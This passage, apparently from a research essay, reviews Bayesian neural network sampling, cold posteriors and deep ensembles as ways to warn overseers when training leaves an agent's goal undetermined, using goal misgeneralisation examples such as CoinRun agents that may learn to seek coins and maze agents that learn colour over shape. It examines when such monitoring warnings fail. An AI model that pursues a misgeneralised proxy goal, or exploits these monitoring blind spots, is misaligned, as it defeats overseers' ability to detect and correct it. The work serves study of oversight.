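The researchers ran this on 512 TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning. One network was a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, trained on 40,960 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The other, a CNN-LSTM, classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A single sample of the image network took 70,248 steps and about an hour. Three chains produced 720 samples, which took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 passes for an ordinary network. Without artificial sharpening of the posterior, the average of these samples classified 89.6% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 networks.

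The researchers used a statistic called R̂ to check whether the chains were sampling from the same distribution. It compares the variance of the pooled chains with the variance within each chain, and a value near 1 means that one chain contains nearly as much variety as several. For predictions, R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities and 98% of the IMDB ones. For the weights, most values were small but some were very large, so the chains had stayed in different parts of weight space. Many different settings of the weights give the same function, so this is less worrying than it sounds.

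The samples also showed the kind of disagreement that a warning requires. On some test images, some samples gave the correct class a probability of nearly 0, while others gave it nearly 1.

However, the researchers calculated R̂ on ordinary test images. They also compared each chain's predictions with those of the other two combined, using both ordinary images and CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur and similar corruptions added. The most probable class matched on 94% of ordinary images but only 86% of altered ones. Even this reference is thus less reproducible on unfamiliar inputs, where an overseer would need it most. No test can rule out a large region that all the chains missed, and *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that later researchers have questioned whether these chains fully explored the posterior.

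The same comparison used total variation to measure how close the methods that need less compute came to the exact posterior. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, so 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap.

| Method | Same top class, ordinary images | Same top class, altered images | Total variation, ordinary | Total variation, altered | Accuracy, altered images |
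|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (one chain against the other two) | 94.0% | 86.0% | 0.074 | 0.133 | 70.9% |
| SGLD with momentum and a cyclical step size | 92.7% | 80.9% | 0.099 | 0.194 | 76.4% |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 78.0% | 0.110 | 0.214 | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 79.3% | 0.115 | 0.220 | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 75.5% | 0.136 | 0.245 | 75.4% |
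| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 72.0% | 0.190 | 0.334 | 71.0% |

Deep ensembles, which many people regard as non-Bayesian, came closer to the reference than mean-field inference on every measure and were about as close as SGLD. The ensemble tested had 50 members, though, ten times the usual number.

These figures compare predictions averaged over the sampled models, so a method could match the reference closely and still give the wrong amount of disagreement among those models.

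### Why the best approximation did worst on altered images

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most accurate method on ordinary images but the least accurate on altered ones (last column of the table), slightly behind even a single ordinary network, which surprised Izmailov and colleagues. Compared with plain SGLD, the cyclical sampler matched the reference better but was less accurate on altered images. They suggest that a Bayesian method that does well on corrupted data may be approximating the posterior poorly.

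Their follow-up on covariate shift, meaning a change in the inputs between training and use, attributes the problem to directions that training never constrains. The posterior keeps random weights in those directions, and an altered input can activate them. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by adding noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The noise badly hurt the Bayesian average's performance but hardly affected an ordinary network's. When they instead added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

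The faster methods avoid much of this damage because they leave out some of the posterior's spread over weights that the data don't constrain. A deep ensemble averages networks in which the penalty has already pushed unconstrained weights towards zero, and dropout modifies one such network. Mean-field inference cannot keep the spread along a combination of weights, as in the linear example, but it can when the data leave a single weight free, such as one attached to a pixel that is always black. A Gaussian approximation with full correlations would have the same trouble as the exact posterior. On digits covered in random noise, the ordinary network scored 70.6%, mean-field inference 62.5% and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 43.2%.

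### Would the same spread help a warning?

A warning needs disagreement on strange inputs, not accuracy, so prior spread ought to help, but the evidence so far is modest.

One test measured whether networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less confident about images from other datasets, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On photographs of house numbers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.881 and the deep ensemble 0.853. On CIFAR-100, whose images are more like the training set, they scored 0.857 and 0.853. A specialised detector that does not sample networks scored 0.991 on the house numbers and 0.882 on CIFAR-100. In this test, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did only slightly better than the ensemble despite needing far more compute. However, the test used the confidence of the averaged prediction and not the disagreement between samples.

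The spread also responds to things other than differences in goals. In the covariate-shift experiments, one Bayesian network's accuracy fell to chance when the researchers brightened the digits or added fog, while a deep ensemble's stayed above 90%. Failures on foggy images give no information about which goal each sample would pursue on clear ones, so an overseer would get many false alarms. The strength of the warning also depends on the prior. Foong and colleagues note that a standard normal prior on every weight of a modest four-layer network gives outputs with a standard deviation of around 1,000 before training.

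Moving the coin might not trigger this effect at all. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, first process small patches, so whether an image is new to their first layer depends on whether its patches are new. Izmailov and colleagues found that shifting a whole digit sideways leaves the statistics of its patches almost unchanged, and that convolutional Bayesian networks handle such shifts very well. Moving a coin in CoinRun is more like shifting a digit than adding noise, since most of the resulting patches have appeared in training. Any disagreement would have to come from later layers, which combine "coin" and "wall" into a decision, and we can predict much less about those layers from the theory.

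The experiment most similar to learning a proxy goal used images of digits with ten added pixels that indicated the correct answer during training but not in the test. A network could learn to read the digit or the pixels. Among convolutional networks, a single ordinary network scored 48.6%, the Bayesian average 64.3% and an ensemble of ten 73.0%. Among simpler, fully connected networks, the Bayesian average scored 90.8% and both alternatives 88.7%. Averaging over the posterior therefore reduced reliance on the shortcut, which would make sense if some samples had learned to read the digits. But the researchers reported only accuracy and likelihood, so we don't know whether the samples disagreed enough to alert an overseer.

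### Cheaper sampling since 2021

Sampling takes far less compute than it used to. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling now takes about as long as ordinary training, provided each chain has a good starting point. The usual method is to train a deep ensemble and start a chain from each member. In the benchmarks of *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), drawing 1,000 samples per chain added only 25% to the compute needed for the ensemble, and the results beat the ensemble, Laplace and mean-field inference. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) extends this kind of sampler to small batches of data and to an image model with 22 million weights, where it outperformed older stochastic-gradient samplers with the same tuning budget.

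Using the samples still takes a lot of computation, since each one has to process every new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that it can take up to 1,000 times as much as running one network. That much computation could be more practical for a check before deployment than for a monitor that runs all day.

Other recent results are less favourable to sampling. In experiments reported in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), variational inference gave better uncertainty estimates overall than Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of samplers that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* finds that once ensembles are large enough, adding spread around each member does not help on data similar to the training data. Neither finding shows which method is better at revealing that training has left the goal undetermined, because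 data similar to the training data do not distinguish between the possible goals.

Sommer and Rügamer also make the 2021 mixing results less reassuring. They accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for networks of this size, and warn that checks based on predictions can favour chains that are misleadingly similar. They add that sampling paths in such large spaces tend to stay local, whereas the 2021 study found that a single chain could reach very varied predictions.

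If the paths do stay local, the new recipe has the same weakness as the ensemble it starts with. Ten chains of 1,000 samples each give 10,000 networks but only ten starting points. If 5% of training runs produce a coin-seeker and no chain crosses from one goal to the other, there is a 60% chance that all 10,000 networks run past the coin. Drawing more samples from the same chains would not reduce that chance.

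## What do cold posteriors reveal about this uncertainty?

More accurate sampling helps an overseer only if the posterior describes the uncertainty well. In 2020, researchers found that the posteriors of two standard networks predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way, and that artificially sharpening them fixed the problem. Sharpening also makes the sampled networks more alike, so it could remove the disagreement that a warning depends on. This risk depends on how one sharpens the posterior and why sharpening helps.

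### Two ways to cool a posterior

A cold posterior is the whole posterior raised to the power 1/T, for a temperature T below 1:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 0.01, the posterior is raised to the power of 100. This has the same effect on the likelihood as copying every training example 100 times, and it also sharpens the prior. As T approaches 0, the probability concentrates at the posterior's highest point and the samples stop differing.

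The alternative is to apply the exponent to the likelihood alone:

p_T(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w)

This still counts the data 100 times but leaves the prior unchanged. Practitioners of variational inference often do this by giving the Kullback–Leibler term in their objective a weight below 1.

Raising a Gaussian to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T. With a Gaussian prior, cooling the whole posterior (T < 1) therefore amounts to tempering the likelihood and multiplying the prior variance by T. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) considers this practically equivalent to tempering only the likelihood, if one tries enough prior variances and keeps the one that predicts best.

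They are very different for the purpose of warning overseers, as the earlier linear example shows. In that example, a coin and the end of the level appeared together in all 100 training points. The table gives the exact variance when the two appear together, as in training, and when a coin appears alone.

| Posterior | Variance at (1, 1), coin at the end | Variance at (1, 0), coin alone | Ratio |
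|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Whole posterior cooled to T = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 50 |
| Likelihood alone tempered at T = 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 5,000 |

Cooling the whole posterior multiplies both variances by 0.01. An alarm with a fixed threshold of, say, 0.1 would stop working, but one that compares each input with familiar inputs would still go off. Tempering only the likelihood shrinks the variance of w₁ + w₂ but leaves the variance of w₁ − w₂ at 2, no matter how many times we count the data.

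Even when a relative alarm still works, cooling changes the samples an overseer would inspect. At T = 1, some samples value a lone coin at about 1 and others at about 0. Cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.01 reduces the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.07, which puts both of those values about seven standard deviations from the mean of 0.5. Nearly every sample then values the coin at about 0.5, and none resembles the intended goal or the proxy.

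### Better predictions at lower temperatures

The 2020 finding comes from *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* by Wenzel, Roth and colleagues. They cooled the whole posterior of a ResNet-20 that classified CIFAR-10 photographs and of a CNN-LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews. They sampled with a method similar to SGLD, but with momentum. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study used the same two tasks a year later.

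The image classifier's accuracy and likelihood improved markedly once the temperature fell below 1/10. Even at T = 0.0001, its samples predicted better than those at T = 1 and better than one ordinary network. The text classifier did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. Cooling also improved calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Earlier papers had used temperatures between 1/5 and less than 1/1,000, in one case because of a coding mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published deep network that performed well at T = 1.

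If the prior and likelihood are right, the exact posterior gives the best predictions on average. So if cooling the posterior improves predictions, the sampler, the prior or the likelihood must be at fault. The first tests were of the sampler. The measured values of its momentum variables matched the distribution that theory predicts. On small networks with data generated from the prior itself, where the uncooled posterior (T = 1) has to be best, the sampler agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and cooling brought no benefit.

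They also varied the batch size from 32 to 256 images. The best temperature stayed below 1 throughout, so noise from small batches could not be the whole explanation. The small number of samples, 27 for the image classifier, could not fully explain it either, because T = 1 still did worse when they extrapolated to infinitely many samples.

That left the prior and the likelihood, and they suspected the prior. Before any training, a typical network drawn from the prior gave high probability to the same few classes whatever the image. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the cold posterior effect, which grew stronger in larger networks.

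### Do standard likelihoods give the data too little weight?

Aitchison (2020) attributes the cold posterior effect to the way people build datasets in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*. Suppose S people label each image, and the dataset keeps only the images on which they all agree. If a model gives each person a probability p of choosing "cat", they all choose it with probability p^S. The correct likelihood is then the usual one raised to the power S, which is likelihood tempering with T = 1/S. The match is only approximate, because the discarded images also carry information that the model never sees.

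Aitchison tested this on Galaxy Zoo 2, which has galaxy images with about 50 volunteer classifications each. On the 12,500 images with the most agreement, cooling reduced the test error by a factor of about three. On 12,500 randomly chosen images, it changed the error by only about 20%. A second test used CIFAR-10 images with labels from about 50 people each. Training on all the labels almost removed the effect, though Aitchison grants that 50 labels make the likelihood 50 times stronger, which is very similar to tempering it. Adding random errors to the labels weakened the effect and eventually reversed it.

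However, Noci and colleagues found no cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers when they trained on the original images alone, although people had curated both datasets. They then used trained networks as artificial labellers, and the effect appeared only when they curated both the training and test sets. Some of the benefit may therefore come from testing on unambiguous images, where high confidence scores better.

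Data augmentation has stronger support as a cause. This common practice trains the network on flipped and shifted copies of each image. Izmailov and colleagues tested its effect using Wenzel and colleagues' code for the image classifier. Cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation but lowered it from 86.9% to 85.2% without it.

They also ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the film reviews, which involve no augmentation, at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. Accuracy and likelihood were best at T = 1, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. Using Wenzel and colleagues' code with default settings, they got 85.5% accuracy on this task at T = 1, compared with the 81% originally reported. Kapoor and colleagues also conclude, in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022), that the cold posterior effect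 nearly disappears without augmentation, including in all of the original examples.

A plausible reason is that a flipped photograph adds some information, but less than a new photograph would, and the usual likelihood has no correct way to count it. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) models the correlation between copies and proves that tempering approximates the correct posterior, and matches it in simplified settings. But *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) still finds the effect with several likelihoods that treat augmentation in a principled way, so it argues that the effect cannot be dismissed as an artefact of a wrong likelihood.

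A third possibility is that the likelihood misstates how noisy the labels are. Kapoor and colleagues argue that standard classifiers provide no way to express a belief about label noise. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) recounts that modelling the noise correctly removed part of the effect but not all of it. In the linear example, this explanation can be exact. If the true noise variance is 0.01 but the model assumes 1, tempering the likelihood at T = 0.01 gives the correct model's posterior.

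Curation, augmentation and misstated noise all mean that the data should get more weight than they do. I think this is the most reassuring kind of explanation for an overseer, since the remedy is to temper only the likelihood. In the linear example, this tempering leaves the variance for a lone coin at 0.50.

### Is the prior to blame?

A bad prior would be more worrying, because any disagreement about a lone coin comes from the prior. Noci and colleagues tested for a bad prior by shrinking the dataset, since the prior matters more with less data. They trained on between 4,096 and 32,768 house-number photographs, without augmentation, and found that cooling helped more on the smaller sets. The curation explanation does not predict this trend. In a toy problem with two clusters of points that a straight line separates best, the cold posterior also gave a simpler boundary than the posterior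 at T = 1, which suggests that the standard prior favours overcomplicated functions.

Other evidence comes from changing the prior. Fortuin and colleagues tried heavy-tailed priors, which allow occasional very large weights. Noci and colleagues report that these priors improved predictions and reduced the cold-posterior effect in fully connected networks. The same priors could remove the effect in convolutional networks, though performance improved less. Priors with correlated weights improved the predictions of convolutional networks but did not seem to reduce the effect. With data augmentation, neither kind of prior removed the effect in convolutional networks.

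In their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study, Izmailov and colleagues found that the prior made little difference. Every prior variance they tried gave better predictions than ordinary training. On film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies of 86.3%, 86.6% and 86.9%.

This gives an overseer little reassurance, because test reviews resemble training reviews. In the linear example, a tighter prior on the coin's weight removed the warning about a lone coin while barely changing the variance on familiar inputs. Two priors can therefore lead to equal accuracy on a test set but opposite conclusions about whether training settled the goal.

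### Underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only if it makes the posterior underfit. Here, a posterior underfits if some other distribution over networks would do better on both the training data and new data.

The argument tempers only the likelihood. Let λ = 1/T, and let the training loss be the average of −log p(D | w) over the sampled networks. Then:

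d(training loss)/dλ = −Var[log p(D | w)]

Cooling never raises the training loss, because the rate at which it lowers that loss is a variance, which cannot be negative. In practice, cooling always lowers the training loss. Zhang defines the cold-posterior effect as occurring when slight cooling also lowers the loss on new data. The original posterior was then underfitting, since both losses can fall together.

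This result is consistent with all the causes above, so it cannot show which one is responsible. In Zhang's experiments, for instance, augmentation strengthened the effect by making the underfitting worse. The result is useful to an overseer mainly when the effect is absent. A posterior with a wrong prior or likelihood can overfit instead, and then cooling will not help. So even if T = 1 gives the best predictions, the prior or likelihood may still be wrong.

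Zhang also proves that a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of another model, whose prior and likelihood both depend on T. Wenzel and colleagues had rejected an earlier argument of this kind, which changed only the likelihood. If Zhang is right, cooling is consistent with Bayesian inference, and choosing a temperature means choosing a model. But comparing models on held-out data only tests them on inputs like those in that data.

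### How much depends on the approximation?

Poor approximation of the posterior cannot be the only cause of the cold posterior effect. Noci and colleagues cite earlier work by Adlam and colleagues, who produced the effect in Gaussian process regression, where one can calculate the posterior exactly. A model that overestimated the noise was enough to cause it. But the approximation can still determine how large the effect is.

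In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin compared seven methods that practitioners use: two forms of mean-field variational inference, a linearised Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, and four ensembles whose members repel one another (two through their weights and two through their outputs). They combined each method with four priors (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) on three image datasets (handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10). They cooled the whole posterior from T = 1 to T = 10⁻⁷ and left out data augmentation so that it could not confound the results.

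For any one method and dataset, the curves for the four priors largely overlapped. The choice of method mattered much more. Mean-field inference showed a strong cold-posterior effect and had the lowest accuracy even at its best temperature. Results for the Laplace approximation varied. Ensembles that repel weights were relatively stable across the temperature range, and ensembles that repel outputs were slightly more sensitive. Fortuin's earlier results with heavy-tailed priors came from a sampler, so the influence of the prior may depend on the method.

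The study covers only simple priors with fixed settings. The researchers chose learning rates and batch sizes by validation accuracy, and those choices may not suit measures of uncertainty. They advise choosing a method first, then tuning the temperature on validation data, and only then considering different simple priors.

That advice is sensible for prediction, but following it could ruin a warning. Odgers and colleagues showed earlier that mean-field inference can overestimate the variance of predictions while underestimating the variance of the weights, and that cooling partly corrects for this. Both errors occur in the linear example, where mean-field inference doubles the predictive variance on the familiar input but gives each weight only about a fiftieth of its exact variance.

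Cooling the mean-field solution to T = 0.5 lowers the variance for familiar inputs to the correct 0.010. It also halves the variance for a lone coin from 0.010 to 0.005 (a hundredth of the exact value), so the model becomes even more overconfident about the coin.

Tempering only the likelihood does not protect the warning under a mean-field approximation. Independent Gaussians cannot represent the free direction w₁ − w₂ separately, so extra weight on the data narrows every direction. At T = 0.01, the mean-field variance for a lone coin falls to 0.0001, while the exact posterior keeps it at 0.50. This matters in practice because people most often temper the likelihood alone in variational inference.

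### Why deep networks may behave differently

The posterior in the linear example has a single peak, which cooling narrows evenly. A deep network's posterior can have separate peaks for different goals, in which case cooling also changes how much probability each peak holds.

The probability in a posterior peak depends on the peak's height and width. Cooling raises the ratio of two peaks' heights to the power 1/T but doesn't change the ratio of their widths, at least for peaks with a Gaussian shape. Suppose coin-seeking networks hold 2% of the posterior at T = 1 and right-going networks hold the rest. If the coin-seekers' peak is half as high as the other, cooling the posterior to T = 0.1 reduces their share to 0.004%. If it is twice as high, their share rises to 91%. Cooling can therefore shrink or increase the intended goal's share of the posterior, depending on a small difference in height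 that nobody is likely to know in advance.

Tempering only the likelihood avoids this problem if both kinds of network fit the training data equally well. But it magnifies any difference in fit. If the whole training set is twice as likely under the best right-going network as under the best coin-seeker, tempering at T = 0.01 raises that ratio from 2 to about 10³⁰.

Low temperatures also make sampling harder. To move from one peak to another, a sampler has to pass through less probable networks, and cooling makes those networks even less probable. Wenzel and colleagues note that researchers often raise the temperature above 1 to help samplers move between peaks. At a low temperature, a sampler that starts among right-going networks will probably stay there, regardless of the coin-seekers' share of the posterior.

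Agents must also turn their estimates into actions, and this can hide a difference that remains in the variances. Suppose an agent in the linear example fetches a lone coin whenever it values the coin above 0.3. At T = 1, 61% of samples fetch it, so the disagreement is nearly one bit. With the whole posterior at T = 0.01, 99.7% fetch it and the disagreement falls to 0.03 bits, even though the ratio of the variances has not changed.

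Some experimental evidence suggests that cooling removes spread far from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits and tested it on digits with added noise. At one high noise level, an ordinary network scored nearly 60%, while individual samples from the posterior at T = 1 scored about 20%. Cooling the posterior to T = 0.001 closed the gap. They attribute this to the cold posterior concentrating on solutions like those that ordinary training finds. This improves accuracy, but the samples then give an overseer little information beyond what one ordinary network would provide. They measured accuracy, not disagreement between samples, so it remains unknown how much cooling would weaken a warning.

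### Choosing a temperature for a warning

If sharpening a posterior by lowering its temperature improves its predictions, then its likelihood, prior or approximation is wrong, and an overseer has less reason to trust its uncertainty anywhere. But a temperature that fixes the predictions may not fix the uncertainty about goals.

Developers choose the temperature on held-out data from the training distribution, which in CoinRun would be new levels with the coin at the end. Those levels provide evidence about how confident a network should be about jumping over an obstacle, but not about how widely the samples should differ when the coin is in the middle. In the linear example, the two kinds of cooling at T = 0.01 give almost identical predictions on held-out data, but their variances for a lone coin are 0.005 and 0.50.

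Held-out scores may not be enough to determine the temperature. Cheng and colleagues built ensembles with repelling weights, and the ensembles' accuracy changed little between T = 1 and T = 10⁻⁷. But cooling the whole posterior over that range in the linear example would shrink the variance for a lone coin by a factor of ten million.

T = 1 therefore seems the better default for a warning. If there is a specific reason to give the data more weight, such as known curation or augmentation, an overseer could temper only the likelihood, provided the method can represent directions that the data don't constrain. Raising T above 1 would make the samples disagree more, but they would also fit the training levels less well, and many would disagree only because they play badly.

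At any temperature, the threshold should be set relative to the disagreement on familiar levels. But strong cooling can push that baseline close to zero, which makes even trivial differences look large.

A more relevant way to choose the temperature would be to build tasks with a known ambiguity between two goals, train on levels that do not resolve it, and see at which temperatures the posterior samples split between the goals. The cold-posterior experiments described here did not do this. Even if someone did, a temperature that worked for coins and walls might not work for another pair of goals, because the posterior's peaks would have different heights and widths.

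## Do separately trained networks learn different goals?

An ensemble can reveal an unsettled goal only if networks trained with different random seeds sometimes learn different goals. The seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, and for a game-playing agent it can also determine which levels the agent trains on. Networks that differ only in their seeds often behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, but in some cases nearly all of them learn the same shortcut.

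### Equal scores, different functions

The best-known evidence of variation is from 2019 and 2020, in models much smaller than today's. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated why ensembles did better than the Bayesian approximations of the time. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and counted how often two networks gave the same image different labels. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed. Networks from separate runs were about equally accurate but disagreed much more, and their weight vectors were almost at right angles.

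The researchers also gave the networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They measured the spread among five networks' predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is proportional to the disagreement measure defined earlier.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
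| Snapshots of one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian around one solution | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian around one solution | 0.034 |

Samples drawn around one solution could be far apart in weight space and still make similar predictions. This supports the earlier concern that methods built around a single network miss other peaks of the posterior. Even a cyclical sampler designed to visit several peaks produced less variety than separate training runs.

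In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested whether such differences matter in practice. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not predict its score on the altered ones. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same classes.

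D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a failure in which using the shortcut improves predictions on the training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information that the rest of the photograph might not contain, so any network that made the best possible predictions would use them. Networks trained from different seeds should then all make the same mistake, and an ensemble of them would give no warning.

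*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports the experiment closest to a choice between an intended rule and a proxy. McCoy and colleagues took 100 copies of BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained each to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On new examples like those in training, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

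The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so that "the judge thanked the actor" would imply "the actor thanked the judge". On pairs that swap subject and object in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the copies that followed the shortcut and those that used syntax sat in separate basins of the training loss, as assumed earlier for coin-seeking and right-going networks.

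Passive sentences gave a very different result. No copy scored above 4% on pairs such as "the judge was thanked by the actor" and "the judge thanked the actor", and the mean was 1%. If every copy had answered with full confidence, disagreement would have averaged at most 0.70 bits on the swapped pairs and at most 0.08 bits on the passive ones. Disagreement within the same ensemble could therefore reveal one consequence of the shortcut and give almost no sign of another, even though the copies were wrong more often on the second. A majority vote would usually have been wrong on the swapped pairs, so the disagreement would not have identified the better rule.

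### Noise or a different rule?

Some disagreement between networks trained with different seeds has nothing to do with what they learned to detect. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The most accurate run beat the least accurate by 1.4 percentage points. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Whether a network got one image wrong was also almost independent of whether it got another wrong.

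On test data from the training distribution, the runs disagreed about individual images, but none was reliably better than the others. Jordan found real differences in quality when the test data came from a different distribution. D'Amour and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On ImageNet, the spread of accuracy across their 50 copies was consistent with randomly scattered errors (p = 0.20), but on ObjectNet it was not (p = 0.002).

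An overseer could use the same idea to interpret an alarm. Suppose five of ten agents fetch the coin in each of 20 levels where it has been moved. The average disagreement doesn't depend on which five fetch it. If the same five do so every time, the ensemble probably contains two goals, whereas if the five change from level to level, the agents are more likely to differ in small details of how they move. The overseer can check this using the recordings already collected.

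### Changing only the seed of an agent

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test on more than 1,000 agents. They built on a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which agents learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agents reliably went for the gem across several seeds, which suggested that they had learned the goal's colour and not its shape.

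Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the original game shrank its images so much that the line was invisible about half the time. They made a simpler version with small mazes and clearly visible objects, which cut training time from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes. They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each on 1,000 new mazes.

Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of the agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference. But when the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most could still navigate in both tests. An overseer who tested only with the red line would have seen an ensemble that mostly agreed.

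A screen makes yellow by combining red and green, and the network receives each colour as a separate channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that agents mostly learned to find the yellow line through one of these channels, more or less arbitrarily, and that shape mattered little. An agent that relies on the green channel can see a green line, so it may appear to prefer lines. This account is incomplete, because an agent's preference between red and green lines explained only 56% of the variation in its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel against a black background, also split roughly evenly when choosing between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

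An overseer could easily misread such an alarm. The agents did differ, but it would have been wrong to conclude that some had learned shape and others colour. If an overseer acted on that conclusion by adding training levels to teach the agents about shape, the agents might still rely on a colour channel as much as before.

Some behaviours were also very rare. In a batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. At that rate, it would take about 1,530 training runs to have a 95% chance of producing at least one such agent, or roughly 1,000 GPU hours in the simple maze and 61,000 in the original.

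### Why most seeds may find the same shortcut

McCoy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with training data designed to fit two rules of grammar. It used 100 copies of each of six types of network. For some types, almost every copy learned the same rule, while for others the copies split between the two. The type of network can therefore determine whether an ensemble shows the ambiguity, even when the data are equally ambiguous.

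One explanation is that ordinary training already behaves somewhat like sampling from a posterior. Two 2017 papers developed this idea for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting a network's weights using small batches of data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* considers SGD with a constant step size. The weights move to a low point of the loss and then keep bouncing around it, and with the right settings the values they take approximate the posterior near that point. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* adds that a true posterior sampler would land in each low point with probability proportional to its evidence, which depends on the low point's depth and width. SGD would match such a sampler if its noise were equally strong in every direction and never changed, which is not generally true.

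*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tests the idea by comparing functions instead of weights. For several standard networks and datasets, it estimates two probabilities for a function f that makes no errors on the training set S:

- P_SGD(f | S), the chance that a training run ends at f
- P_B(f | S), the posterior probability of f, given zero training error

The two were strongly correlated. In both cases, a tiny fraction of the functions accounted for most of the probability, and those functions tended to be simple. This suggests that the bias toward simple functions comes mainly from the network's design, because random weights already produce such functions more often. SGD largely preserves this bias and adds smaller effects of its own.

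To the extent that this result holds for agents, an ensemble approximates the posterior fairly well. But it then also reproduces the prior's bias toward some goals over others, which makes it less useful as a warning. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bit needed to describe a function halves its probability. A goal that takes ten more bits to describe than "go right" would then appear in about one training run in 1,000. If collecting coins is such a goal, all the agents in nearly every ensemble would run past the coin, and the same would be true of nearly every set of exact posterior samples.

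Agreement between seeds is weak evidence that the data allow only one solution. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, note that different starting weights do not always produce significantly different models. When they added a penalty that forced models to rely on different features, the models found useful features that standard training had missed, so the training data had supported other solutions all along. Training models to differ on purpose is a separate technique from changing the seed, and it has its own drawbacks.

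### When the spread comes only from the starting weights

But training does not always approximate the posterior. The linear example illustrates Young's point that an ensemble's spread can depend on the size of its starting weights. In that example, the coin and the end of the level always appear together, so each step of gradient descent changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount. Their sum moves towards 1, but w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value.

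If each starting weight has a variance of 1, the same as the prior, the trained networks' predictions for a lone coin have a variance of 0.50, which happens to equal the exact posterior's value. If a designer who prefers small starting weights uses a starting variance of 0.01 instead, the variance for a lone coin is only 0.005, even though the evidence is the same.

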